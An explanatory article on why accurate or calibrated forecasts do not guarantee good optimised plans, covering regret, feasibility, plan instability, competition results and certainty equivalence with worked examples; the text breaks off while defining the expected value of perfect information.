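# Robustness of optimised decisions to forecast error: why a reliable forecast does not guarantee a reliable optimal solution

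## How a forecast becomes an optimised plan

Predict-then-optimise is a two-step procedure for making plans that depend on a quantity nobody knows yet. First, a forecaster estimates the quantity, such as tomorrow's electricity prices or next month's demand for a spare part. Then a planner enters the estimate into an optimisation model, a mathematical description of the available choices and their costs, and a program called a solver finds the cheapest plan, taking the estimate as the true value. Firms use this procedure to route vehicles, order stock and choose investments. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) describes a vehicle-routing system that may go through both steps several times a day. A statistical model predicts the travel time on every road from traffic, weather and the calendar, and a solver picks routes from the predicted times.

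Analysts usually build the forecasting model to be as accurate as possible, without considering the optimisation model that will use its output. Smet (2025), in *Simulating Classification Models for Ex-Ante Evaluation of Predict-Then-Optimize Methods*, points out that this approach assumes more accurate predictions lead to better decisions. A perfect forecast does give the best possible plan, as Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) observe in *Decision-Focused Learning*. But real forecasts contain some error, and one that scores well on the usual measures can still produce a plan that costs too much, violates a constraint, delivers less value than predicted or changes every time the forecast is revised.

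### The parts of an optimisation model

Decision variables are the quantities the planner can choose. The objective is the quantity the planner wants to minimise, such as cost, or maximise, such as profit. Constraints are the limits that any acceptable plan must meet.

Beck and Guttmann-Beck, in *Linear Programming Formulations*, illustrate all three with a small diet problem. A buyer wants the cheapest menu of wheat and corn that supplies at least 3 units of minerals, 6 of protein and 5 of vitamins. A kilogram of wheat costs $0.40 and contains 1, 6 and 1 units of the three nutrients. A kilogram of corn costs $0.60 and contains 1, 2 and 5. With x₁ kilograms of wheat and x₂ of corn, the model is:

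minimise 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

subject to x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 (minerals), 6x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 6 (protein), x₁ + 5x₂ ≥ 5 (vitamins), and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0.

A feasible plan is one that satisfies every constraint. For example, three kilograms of wheat and one of corn is a feasible plan that costs $1.80. An optimal plan is a feasible plan that no other feasible plan beats. Here it is 2.5 kilograms of wheat and 0.5 of corn, which costs $1.30. That menu supplies exactly the required 3 units of minerals and 5 of vitamins, so those two constraints are binding, meaning the plan meets them with no slack. The protein constraint is not binding, because the menu supplies 16 units and only 6 are required. This difference matters when the data are in doubt, because the menu would still be adequate if wheat held a little less protein than the table gives, but would fail if wheat held a little less vitamin.

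The diet problem is a linear program because its objective and constraints are weighted sums of the decision variables, and the variables may take fractional values. An integer program requires the variables to be whole numbers, and a mixed-integer program requires this of only some of them. Requiring whole numbers lets a model express yes-or-no choices, such as 1 for opening a warehouse and 0 for leaving it shut, but it also makes most problems much harder to solve.

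The remaining numbers in the model, such as the prices and nutrient contents, are its parameters, which the planner does not choose. The *Terminology* page of Operations Research Models and Methods, a teaching site by Paul Jensen, states that the model is not completely determined until every parameter has a known value. The history of the diet problem, which Beck and Guttmann-Beck also recount, shows how much the solution can depend on those values. In 1947 Jack Laderman solved a version with 77 variables for the US army's rations, using nine clerks and 120 person-days of calculation. The optimal diet cost $39.69 per soldier per year, which was 24 cents, or about 0.6 per cent, less than the economist George Stigler had reached by an approximate method. An error of a few per cent in the price of one staple could have reversed the order of the two menus.

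When some parameters lie in the future, the forecast supplies them. Let c stand for their true values, ĉ for the forecast, x for a plan, f(x, c) for its cost, and F(c) for the set of plans that are feasible when the true values are c. Predict-then-optimise solves

minimise f(x, ĉ) over all plans x in F(ĉ).

Minimising with the forecast ĉ produces a plan x(ĉ). When the true values c become known, the planner pays f(x(ĉ), c). The minimisation does not account for how far ĉ might lie from c, so a price forecast of 20 cents leads to the same plan whether the market has barely moved in a month or the forecast is for a day of storms.

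### What "reliable" can mean for a forecast

A forecast may be called reliable for any of several properties. Two of them, bias and accuracy, apply to a point forecast, which is a single predicted value for the unknown quantity. The error is the forecast minus the outcome. Bias is the average error, so errors in opposite directions cancel. Accuracy concerns the size of the errors and is often measured by the mean absolute error, which is the average after dropping the signs. *Error measures*, a chapter in a textbook on demand forecasting, relates bias to the mean of the error distribution and accuracy to its spread. A forecast that is 10 units too high one day and 10 too low the next has no bias and a mean absolute error of 10. Most planners would prefer a forecast that is always 1 unit too high, because its mean absolute error is only 1, even though it has a bias of 1.

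The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an international group of meteorologists, gives another example of how the two properties differ, using an invented year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster predicted rain on 120 days, and it rained on 105 days that year. The forecasts were right on 304 days out of 365, or 83 per cent, but they predicted rain on 14 per cent more days than it fell. A forecaster who picked 105 days at random would have had no such bias but been right only about 59 per cent of the time.

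A probabilistic forecast gives a distribution, a set of quantiles or a set of scenarios, whereas a point forecast gives one number. A probabilistic forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Meteorologists often use "reliability" to mean this property alone. A forecast can be calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. In a place where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces "30 per cent" every morning is calibrated. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* found a milder form of this problem in samples of the US National Weather Service's rain probabilities, which were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but lacking to some degree in accuracy.

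All three properties depend on how forecasts compare with outcomes, not on the user's decision. In 1993 the meteorologist Allan Murphy distinguished a forecast's quality, which is its agreement with what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. The working group uses the same distinction. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. At airports, missing a fog can have such serious consequences that a forecaster may be justified in predicting fog too often, because a deliberately biased forecast can serve users better than an unbiased one.

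### One plan, four ways to fail

A depot must buy 100 kWh of electricity to charge its vans and has to choose one of two hours for the whole session. The forecast price is 20 cents per kWh in hour 1 and 21 cents in hour 2. The site may draw at most 150 kW, and everything else on the site is forecast to draw 50 kW in each hour. Charging draws 100 kW for the full hour, so either hour is feasible, with no slack. The solver returns hour 1, with a forecast cost of $20.

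Prices turn out to be 22 cents in hour 1 and 19 cents in hour 2, and the depot pays $22. We can criticise this bill in two ways.

It is $2 more than the model promised. This shortfall is the plan's disappointment, and for a cost it is

disappointment = f(x(ĉ), c) − f(x(ĉ), ĉ),

the same plan priced twice, once with the true values and once with the forecast.

The bill is also $3 more than it had to be, because the session would have cost $19 in hour 2. This is the regret, the realised cost of the chosen plan minus the cost of the best plan in hindsight:

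regret = f(x(ĉ), c) − f(x(c), c).

Elmachtoub and Grigas call this quantity "SPO loss", from the initials of their title, and Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, calls it the decision loss. A finance director can see the disappointment by comparing the bill with the budget. Finding the regret requires working out what the other hour would have cost, so it may go unnoticed as long as bills come in near their budgets.

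Suppose also that the other load in hour 1 is 52 kW instead of the forecast 50. With the vans charging, the site draws 152 kW and the plan breaks the limit. The forecast was off by about 4 per cent, but the constraint was binding, so any underestimate of the load would have broken it. *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize for Mixed Integer Linear Programs with Unknown Parameters in Constraints* (2023) traces the difficulty to the feasible set, which the planner knows only approximately when solving the model, because the solver searches F(ĉ) while the plan has to lie in F(c).

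The direction of the error decides what kind of harm it does. In a delivery-routing example, Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints*, note that overestimating customers' demand may give a cautious, needlessly costly plan, while underestimating it may give one that cannot be carried out. The depot shows the same asymmetry. With a forecast of 52 kW for hour 1, the solver would have moved the session to hour 2, at a forecast cost of $21. (If the depot could split the session, the model would be a linear program, and the solver would put 98 kWh in hour 1 and 2 kWh in hour 2, for $20.02. The all-or-nothing choice makes the 2 kW expensive.)

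The fourth kind of failure, plan instability, is a large change in the recommended plan after a small change in the forecast. It can appear before anyone knows the true prices. Suppose that on the evening before, the forecaster revises the two prices from 20 and 21 cents to 20.6 and 20.5. Neither price changes by more than 0.6 cents, but hour 2 is now cheaper, so the whole session moves there. Liu notes that in linear programs the optimal plan may jump from one corner of the feasible set to another. At the revised prices, choosing hour 2 saves only 10 cents on a bill of about $20, but the depot's staff have to rearrange their evening.

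The original plan did badly in every respect on the day just described, but these faults can also occur separately. In each case below, the depot starts from the original forecasts, and every value not mentioned matches its forecast.

| What happens | Disappointment | Regret | 150 kW limit | Recommended hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices are 22 and 24 cents | $2 | $0 | kept | unchanged |
| Prices are 20 and 17 cents | $0 | $3 | kept | unchanged |
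| Other load in hour 1 is 52 kW | $0 | −$1 | broken by 2 kW | unchanged |
| Forecast revised to 20.6 and 20.5 cents; both prices are then 20.5 | $0 | $0 | kept | moves to hour 2 |

At prices of 22 and 24 cents, the depot goes over budget, but its plan is still the best available. At 20 and 17 cents, it pays exactly the predicted amount but could have saved $3 with a different plan.

Regret is negative in the third case because the chosen plan is infeasible. The plan used hour 1, which cost $20, but with 52 kW of other load the only feasible session was in hour 2, at $21, so the plan appears $1 better than the best feasible one. Regret cannot fall below zero when the chosen plan is feasible. When a plan breaks a constraint, regret no longer measures its quality, and a planner has to count violations separately or add a penalty for repairing them. *Two-Stage Predict+Optimize* takes the second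 approach. It first corrects the plan to make it feasible, then adds a penalty for the correction to the corrected plan's regret.

Abolghasemi (2022) writes in *The intersection of machine learning with forecasting and optimisation* that how a forecast's accuracy carries over to the decisions made from it is "not evident", and the depot example suggests that the answer depends on the kind of failure. The question is when an accurate, unbiased or calibrated forecast also produces a plan that has a low cost in hindsight, is feasible, costs as much as predicted and remains stable under revision, and what a planner can change when it does not.

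## How closely forecast accuracy tracks the cost of decisions

More accurate forecasts usually lead to cheaper decisions, but in several of the comparisons below, the most accurate forecast did not give the cheapest plan. For one company's spare parts, the more accurate methods tended to give worse service.

### Quality and value

In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) names consistency as a third kind of goodness, besides quality and value. A forecast is consistent if it matches the forecaster's own judgement. Murphy adds that value does not rise in a straight line with quality. If a single score is used to measure all the aspects of quality, value may even fall as that score improves.

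The cost-loss model shows how this can happen. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses it as a simple picture of a choice between acting and doing nothing. Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost for one night at a cost C, and will lose L if frost comes and the orchard is unprotected. When the probability of frost is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection pays whenever p is greater than C/L. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* gives the same threshold. A grower who stands to lose ten times the cost of protection should act at any probability above 10 per cent.

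*Predictability and economic value* defines the value V of a forecast as a share of the largest possible saving:

V = (expense without a forecast − expense with the forecast) / (expense without a forecast − expense with a perfect forecast).

A user without a forecast knows only how often frost occurs, and either always protects or never does. Let α stand for C/L and o for the share of nights with frost. The hit rate H is the share of frosts that the forecaster warned of, and the false alarm rate F is the share of frost-free nights with a warning. Then

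V = [min(α, o) − αF(1 − o) + (1 − α)Ho − o] / [min(α, o) − αo].

H and F have separate weights that depend on α, so two users with different α can rank the same two forecasts differently. In an example of 100 nights, frost occurs on 10. Forecaster A warns of frost on 8 nights, 6 of which have frost. Forecaster B warns on 20 nights, 9 of which have frost. A is right on 94 nights and B on 88. Protection costs $1,000 a night, and the table gives the total expense for each of two growers.

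| Loss from one unprotected frost | No forecast | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $100,000 | $48,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| $2,000 | $20,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 | $10,000 |

The grower with more to lose saves $18,000 by following B, the less accurate forecaster. The other grower does better with A, and would do better with no forecast than with B.

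A probabilistic forecast avoids part of this problem because each user can apply a different threshold to it. ECMWF's *Decisions, decisions* compares a single high-resolution weather forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions. The ensemble had greater value at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast had no value for users with a very high or very low ratio. In NOAA's example, the ensemble one day ahead was also more valuable to most users, but not to those whose loss was between about two and five times the cost of protection.

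According to *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships*, even ranking probability forecasts by accuracy can give a different order from ranking them by value once there are more than two possible weather states. The paper's example is a decision about an orchard, with three weather states and three possible actions.

### What an average error leaves out

An optimisation model makes many linked choices, so the effect of a forecast error depends on where it occurs. Suppose a site must run a 60 kW charging session in one of four hours. Its other load in those hours will be 110, 90, 60 and 90 kW. The site's peak charge in dollars is 0.005 times the square of its highest load in kilowatts. Hour 3 is cheapest, with a peak of 120 kW and a charge of $72.

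| Error in the load forecast | Mean absolute error | Hour the solver picks | Peak charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 kW too low in hour 4 | 10 kW | 4 | $112.50 |
| 40 kW too high in hour 4 | 10 kW | 3 | $72 |
| 40 kW too low in hour 1 | 10 kW | 3 | $72 |
| 40 kW too low in every hour | 40 kW | 3 | $72 |

Only the error in the top row changes the plan, because it makes a busy hour look like the quietest one. The same error does no harm with the opposite sign or in hour 1. The forecast in the bottom row has four times the average error and no regret, since it leaves the order of the hours unchanged. (Its disappointment is large, because the model promised a charge of $32.)

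Averaging errors over several quantities can also hide differences in scale. A score that measures each error relative to the typical size of its own series gives a small building as much weight as a large one, although the large one may account for most of the bill.

### Batteries and lectures at Monash

Most forecasting competitions score only the forecasts. *Comparison and Evaluation of Methods for a Predict+Optimize Problem in Renewable Energy* (Bergmeir, de Nijs and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society's 2021 technical challenge, which also scored decisions. The challenge used data from six buildings and six rooftop solar installations at Monash University in Melbourne. Entrants forecast each building's demand and each installation's output at 15-minute intervals for November 2020, a total of 2,880 values per series. They also scheduled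 batteries and a timetable of lectures and other activities for the month, in ten invented problem instances. The smaller instances had 50 weekly activities and 20 one-off ones, and the larger had 200 and 100. Weekly activities had to take place in working hours, in the right order and in the available rooms, but entrants could drop the one-off ones.

In all, 49 individuals and teams took part, about half of whom attempted only the forecasts. The organisers calculated the cost of a schedule as

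cost = Σₜ (0.25 Pₜ / 1000) eₜ + 0.005 (maxₜ Pₜ)² − profit from one-off activities,

where Pₜ is the net load in kilowatts during quarter-hour t and eₜ is the wholesale price in dollars per megawatt-hour. The squared term is a charge on the highest load of the month, and it can dwarf the cost of the energy. An extra 100 kW for one quarter-hour costs $1.25 at a price of $50 per megawatt-hour. If it also raises the month's peak from 1,000 to 1,100 kW, it adds $1,050.

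The organisers scored forecasts by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), averaged over the 12 series. MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of a simple rule that repeats earlier values from the same point in the seasonal cycle. *State-of-the-art predictive and prescriptive analytics for IEEE CIS 3rd Technical Challenge* (Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi, 2021) describes the winning entry. The seven shortlisted teams finished as follows.

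| Team | MASE | Cost | What it planned on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi | 0.744 | $328,359 | average cost over six scenarios |
| Richard Bean | 0.646 | $335,107 | one forecast |
| Honda Research Institute | 0.856 | $339,160 | one forecast |
| EVERGi | 0.807 | $340,726 | one forecast |
| QSZU-PolyU | 0.775 | $342,810 | one forecast |
| FRESNO | 1.870 | $357,210 | one forecast |
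| Akylas Stratigakos | 0.847 | $363,168 | worst-case cost over scenarios |

Bean had the most accurate forecast on the shortlist, but the winners' schedule cost 2 per cent less with a forecast error 15 per cent higher. The Honda team came third on cost with a very simple demand forecast, the median for the same time of the week over the previous eight weeks. Teams with more accurate forecasts still tended to have lower costs. The rank correlation between error and cost for these seven teams is 0.64, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and −1 means they are opposite, though with so few teams this could be due to chance. In the practice round for October, the winners again had the lowest cost, even though their error of 0.98 was the highest of the five leading teams with a recorded forecast score.

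Factors other than the forecast also affected these comparisons. The teams used different optimisers, and one participant thought that a commercial solver and powerful computers mattered more than the forecast. EVERGi mistakenly used only one of the two batteries, and would otherwise have had the second-lowest cost. FRESNO left out the one-off activities and submitted a faulty solar forecast, which explains much of its high error.

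Teams may also have submitted one forecast for scoring and used another for planning. This would have been sensible because MASE gave all 12 series equal weight, while one building accounted for most of the cost. Among all the November entries that beat the organisers' baseline, Bergmeir and colleagues found almost no correlation between the accuracy of solar forecasts and cost, because solar output was about a tenth of the buildings' load. Errors in forecasts of building demand were more closely related to cost, especially when measured by plain mean absolute error rather than MASE.

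Entrants also had the actual weather and electricity prices for the month they were forecasting. A real operator would have had to forecast both, so the challenge included only part of the usual uncertainty.

Planning over scenarios did not guarantee a low cost. The winners minimised the average cost over their scenarios, a form of stochastic optimisation, but Stratigakos, the only other shortlisted entrant to plan over scenarios, had the highest cost of the seven. Stratigakos guarded against the worst scenario, had limited computing power and put less effort into the forecast, so it is unclear which of these raised the cost.

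The winners' own submissions suggest a closer link between accuracy and cost. When Abolghasemi and Esmaeilbeigi reduced their error from 0.84 to 0.74, their cost fell from $337,625 to $328,359, or about 3 per cent. Some of this saving may have come from a longer search for a schedule, because the later run started from the earlier run's solutions. The solutions also had an optimality gap of nearly 2.5 per cent, so a schedule up to that much cheaper might have existed.

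The link was even weaker in the M6 competition, on financial markets. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 four-week rounds, starting in March 2022, with 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds. In each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would fall in the top fifth of the 100, the next fifth and so on. They also chose how much to invest in each asset, and the organisers scored their risk-adjusted returns.

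Makridakis and colleagues found no clear overall connection between accuracy and investment results. The best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios on average, and the best investors submitted less accurate forecasts. Even among the top teams, forecasting rank accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in investment rank (an R-squared of 0.099), and only 23 per cent beat the forecasting benchmark. As at Monash, teams did not have to base their decisions on the forecasts they submitted. The weak link therefore reflects how people used their forecasts as much as what accurate forecasts could have earned.

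### The same optimiser with different forecasts

A fairer test gives several forecasts to the same optimiser. Abolghasemi and Bean (2022), in *How to predict and optimise with asymmetric error metrics*, did this with Bean's optimiser on one of the small Monash instances, without the one-off activities. They tested six forecasts from the challenge and two they built themselves, allowing the solver 168 hours for each. The mean absolute errors ranged from 59 to 102 kW and the costs from $34,216 to $35,464. Given the true load, the solver found a schedule that cost $32,494.

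The reported correlation between mean absolute error and cost is 0.90. That figure includes the true load as a ninth forecast with no error, and this one distant point greatly strengthens it. Among the eight real forecasts, the correlation is about 0.6. Two of those forecasts had the same mean absolute error, 68 kW, and nearly the same balance of over- and underforecasting, but their costs differed by about $800.

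Abolghasemi and Bean also ran the optimiser on the true loads after raising or lowering all of them by a fixed percentage.

| Size of the error | Mean absolute error | Cost if too high | Cost if too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 kW | $32,715 | $32,514 |
| 20% | 112 kW | $33,229 | $32,646 |
| 30% | 167 kW | $33,331 | $32,920 |
| 40% | 223 kW | $33,815 | $33,842 |
| 50% | 279 kW | $36,338 | $34,204 |

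Nine of these ten distorted inputs gave a cheaper schedule than any real forecast, although most had a far larger average error. Halving every load produced an error of 279 kW, nearly five times that of the best real forecast, but the schedule cost $12 less. As in the charging example, the likely reason is that a proportional error doesn't change which hours are busier than others, whereas a real forecast gets some of them the wrong way round.

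The effect of the error's sign is harder to establish. In the table, overforecasting cost more than underforecasting at every error size except 40 per cent, where the two were almost equal. But across the real forecasts and the true load, cost had a correlation of 0.80 with average underforecasting and only 0.08 with average overforecasting. Only one of the eight real forecasts had more overforecasting than underforecasting, and it had the lowest cost.

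Abolghasemi and Bean explain that when a forecast is too low for a busy period, the optimiser may schedule more activities then because the period looks quiet, which can raise the monthly peak. Cutting every load by the same percentage does not create a false quiet period, which may be why it did less damage. Bean's optimiser also banned battery charging during working hours, partly as a precaution against underforecasts, so they might have done more damage without that rule.

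All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the search. The solver proved its schedule optimal for only one forecast. For the others, it could not rule out schedules 3 to 10 per cent cheaper for the loads it was given. The schedules from the eight real forecasts differ in cost by less than 4 per cent, so the order of any two could be due to the search rather than the forecasts.

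### Retail stock and spare parts

Inventory is easier to study because a computer can simulate thousands of ordering decisions. Much of this work uses data from M5, a 2020 forecasting competition on sales at Walmart. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) simulated an order-up-to policy, in which the shop regularly orders enough to bring its stock back to a target level. It compared popular methods of producing quantile forecasts and counted the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost at least as much as losing sales. When losing sales cost more, the best method for the shop was not always the most accurate, especially for products with irregular demand and for short intervals between orders.

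*Beyond Accuracy* (Marik, Saha and Chatterjee, 2026), a small benchmark, shows this dependence on relative costs. It tested seven forecasting methods on one category of food sold in California, over a final 28-day period. Each day the simulated shop ordered exactly the forecast amount. It paid 1 unit for every item left over and, in the main test, 5 for every item it was short. The table gives each method's average daily cost and its root mean squared error (RMSE), which penalises large errors more heavily than small ones.

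| Method | RMSE | Cost if a shortage costs 2 | Cost if a shortage costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 2.207 | 1.858 | 3.704 |
| Temporal CNN | 2.260 | 1.888 | 3.674 |
| XGBoost | 2.294 | 1.926 | 3.839 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.296 | 1.933 | 3.854 |
| ARIMA | 2.636 | 2.179 | 4.258 |
| Holt-Winters | 2.677 | 2.157 | 4.182 |
| Yesterday's sales | 2.909 | 2.259 | 4.521 |

Here, more accurate forecasts generally led to lower costs. With a shortage cost of 5, the rank correlation between error and cost is 0.93, and the cheapest method cost 19 per cent less than using yesterday's sales as the forecast. The accuracy and cost rankings differ only in the order of closely placed methods. The LSTM, a neural network for sequences, was more accurate than the temporal CNN, another neural network. The LSTM was cheaper when the shortage cost was 2, but the CNN was cheaper when it was 5. The CNN met more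 of the demand, 63 per cent against 62, which mattered more at the higher shortage cost. Because the shop carried no safety stock, all seven methods left more than a third of demand unmet, so lower costs partly reflected higher forecasts.

Johann Robette reached a more sceptical conclusion in a 2023 simulation experiment. According to a summary in *Foresight*, a journal for forecasting practitioners, he found that better accuracy does not guarantee a financial benefit and that much of the effort to improve forecasts is wasted. Robette and Alexandre Warembourg have since proposed a way to pick out the products whose forecasts are worth improving. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* likewise notes that inventory results often do not change linearly with forecast error.

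The link can even reverse. Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Service*, compared 38 forecasting methods on the spare parts of a logistics company. Demand for a part was zero in 70 per cent of months, and a customer's order counted as filled only if every item in it was available. Over 20,330 real orders, the rank correlation between accuracy and service was −0.555, so the more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders. On 250 products from M5, where demand was more regular, the correlation was +0.359. (The M5 data contain no multi-item orders, so that figure uses the share of periods in which the shop met all the demand for a product. On that measure, the spare-parts correlation was −0.582.)

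The main explanation is bias. When demand is usually zero, a low forecast is close to the truth most of the time, but it leads to a low stock target. TimesFM, a pretrained general-purpose model, was among the more accurate methods. It filled 54 per cent of orders and held 0.37 times as much stock as a simple rule that repeats the last observation. Croston's method, a standard technique for irregular demand, had more than three times the forecast error of TimesFM but filled 86 per cent of orders, with 1.42 times the stock of the simple rule. Because Croston's method held more stock to fill more orders, a company with high storage costs might still prefer TimesFM.

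These results also depend on the planner using the same safety margin for every method. When Chin and colleagues gave each method the margin that minimised its cost, the correlation weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. About half of the reversal came from applying the same safety margin to forecasts with different biases.

### Changing only the accuracy

Switching from one forecasting method to another rarely changes accuracy alone, because it also alters the bias, the timing of errors and how errors occur together. Smet avoids this by simulating the predictions instead of training a forecasting model. Each item has a true category, such as the priority of a job. At 70 per cent accuracy, the simulation keeps the true category with probability 0.7 and otherwise assigns a wrong one at random. Smet then has a solver plan with the simulated categories and uses the true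 ones to calculate the regret, repeating this 500 times for each problem instance and level of accuracy.

The tests covered three problems: ordering up to 300 jobs on a machine, choosing items of different value for a container of limited capacity, and finding the fastest route through a network of 5,773 road segments. In all three, average regret fell steadily as accuracy rose. The size of the regret varied widely, however, and was much larger when the most important jobs had 128 times the weight of the least important than when they had 8 times the weight.

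Errors also combined differently in the two problems. Smet estimated total regret by adding up the regret that each error would cause alone. For the jobs, this estimate was usually within 0.5 per cent of the simulated figure. For the routes, it could be more than twice the simulated figure when accuracy was low. Two errors about road traffic may each send a driver on the same detour, in which case the estimate counts the regret from that detour twice.

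Smet's simulated errors are independent, whereas a real forecasting model may get many roads wrong on the same stormy day. The steady fall in regret therefore shows what happens when errors become rarer but remain of the same kind. The mixed results from the competitions are consistent with this, because there the kind of error changed too. A large gain in accuracy usually lowers costs, as it did when the food shop stopped relying on yesterday's sales. When forecasts are similarly accurate, the accuracy score is a poor guide to cost, which depends more on whether the errors change the plan and whether they fall in the expensive direction. A planner can check this by running past forecasts through the optimisation model and comparing what the resulting plans would have cost.

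## When planning on the expected value is enough

A plan can cost too much because the forecast was wrong, or because the planner used only part of a correct forecast. To separate these causes, suppose a forecaster knows the exact distribution of the uncertain quantities, but the planner enters only their means into the optimisation model. The result is the expected-value plan, which is optimal if every quantity equals its mean. For some kinds of cost, no other plan is cheaper on average, but for others the expected-value plan is expensive even though the forecast is exact.

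### Linear costs

Suppose the van depot can charge in hour 1 at a fixed 20 cents per kWh, or in hour 2 at a price that will be 15 or 27 cents with equal probability. Charging 100 kWh in hour 2 costs $15 or $27, so the average cost is $21, the same as the cost at the mean price of 21 cents. Hour 1 is cheaper on average, and the planner can tell this from the two mean prices alone.

The same holds for any cost of the form f(x, c) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ in which only the prices c are uncertain. Writing E for the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities,

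E[f(x, c)] = E[c₁]x₁ + … + E[cₙ]xₙ = f(x, E[c]).

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the prices rise and fall together. Every plan's average cost therefore equals its cost at the mean prices, and the plan that is cheapest at those prices is also cheapest on average.

The derivation assumes the constraints contain no unknowns. If the depot's other load is 40 or 60 kW with equal probability, charging at 100 kW meets the 150 kW limit at the mean load of 50 kW but exceeds it half the time.

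The cost must also be linear in all the unknowns together. An electricity bill is price times consumption, and if both are uncertain, its average is E[price] × E[consumption] plus their covariance, which measures how they vary together. Suppose it is equally likely that the depot needs 50 kWh at 10 cents per kWh or 150 kWh at 30 cents. The average bill is $25, whereas the average price times the average consumption is $20.

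Planning on the expected value also requires a planner who cares only about the average. A depot that could not pay a $27 bill, for example, might avoid hour 2 even if that hour had the lower mean price. The forecaster must also supply a mean. Many forecasters minimise the mean absolute error, which leads to the median instead. A spare part with no demand in 70 per cent of months has a median monthly demand of zero, whatever its mean.

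### Quadratic costs and certainty equivalence

The mean can also be enough when the cost is curved. Suppose missing a target costs the square of the miss, (x − D)², where D has mean μ and variance σ². Then

E[(x − D)²] = (x − μ)² + σ².

Uncertainty raises the cost by σ², but it does so for every plan, so x = μ is still the best choice.

Let G(x) = E[f(x, D)] − f(x, μ), the plan's average cost minus its cost at the mean. If G is the same for every plan, the expected-value plan is optimal. This is true of a linear cost, where G is zero, and of the squared miss, where G is σ². More generally, Jensen's inequality shows that G is at least zero if the cost is convex in D, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A model that uses only the mean then never overstates the average cost. For a concave cost, which bends the other way, G is at most zero.

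Certainty equivalence extends the quadratic result to a series of decisions. *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (Theil, 1957) shows that, under certain conditions, a planner who sets every uncertain element to its mean takes the same first-period action as one who maximises expected utility. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Theil credits the original theorem, published in 1956, to the economist Herbert Simon and mentions an application to a paint factory.

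A two-day example shows why the theorem covers only the first action. A factory must make exactly D units over two days, where D is 100 or 140 with equal probability and becomes known after the first day. Each day costs the square of that day's output. If the factory makes u units on day 1, its average cost is

u² + E[(D − u)²] = u² + (120 − u)² + 400,

which is lowest at u = 60. A planner who assumes that D is exactly 120 also makes 60 units on day 1, and expects to make 60 on day 2. In fact day 2's output will be 40 or 80. The expected-value plan gives the right first step, but it predicts a cost of 7,200, and the average is 7,600. The difference of 400 is the variance of demand.

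Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, set out the general version. The objective must be quadratic, and the state of the system must change linearly with the planner's actions and with random shocks. The shocks have a normal distribution, and the planner cannot influence them. The planner first solves the problem as if the whole future were known, then replaces each future value in the solution with its mean, given what is known today. The best achievable value from a starting state y₀ is

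V(y₀) = −y₀′Py₀ − p.

The size of the shocks affects only the constant p, while the decision rule depends on the matrix P. More volatility therefore makes the planner worse off but does not change the optimal decision rule.

Without these premises, the first step can be wrong. Suppose the factory can make at most 70 units a day. The 60-and-60 plan stays within that limit, so the problem doesn't show up in a model that assumes a demand of 120. But if the factory makes 60 units on day 1 and demand turns out to be 140, it would have to make 80 on day 2. To be sure of meeting demand, it must make 70 on day 1, at an average cost of 7,800.

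The result also fails if the unknown multiplies the decision. Suppose a grower wants 100 tonnes of a crop, with a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the harvest and that target. The yield is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 tonnes per hectare. A grower who plans on the mean yield of 1 tonne per hectare plants 100 hectares, and the average penalty is 2,500. Planting 80 hectares reduces it to 2,000, because each extra hectare also widens the range of possible harvests.

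Hansen and Sargent's planner also knows the true model apart from the shocks. For a planner who doubts the model, they derive a modified rule that keeps the optimisation step but takes its forecasts from a deliberately pessimistic model. Under this rule, volatility affects the decision. Birge's *Some Conditions for Optimal Deterministic Solutions to Stochastic Dynamic Linear Programs* gives conditions under which a simple deterministic method still finds the optimal decisions in linear programs with decisions over time.

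### A correct forecast and an expensive plan

A firm must buy capacity before it knows demand, which will be 100 or 140 units with equal probability. Capacity costs 10 a unit, and each unit of unmet demand costs 50. The forecaster knows these probabilities exactly. The cost of buying capacity x is

f(x, D) = 10x + 50 max(D − x, 0).

| Capacity | Cost if demand is 100 | Cost if demand is 140 | Average cost |
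|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 120, the mean | 1,200 | 2,200 | 1,700 |
| 140 | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Chosen after seeing demand | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,200 |

If the model assumes the mean demand of 120, the optimal capacity is 120 and the predicted cost is 1,200. The average cost at that capacity is actually 1,700, so the understatement, G, is 500. G is zero at capacities of 100 and 140, so in this example using the mean makes the plan whose cost is most understated look best.

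The value of the stochastic solution (VSS) is the saving from planning on the whole distribution instead of its mean:

VSS = 1,700 − 1,400 = 300.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the further saving from knowing demand before choosing:

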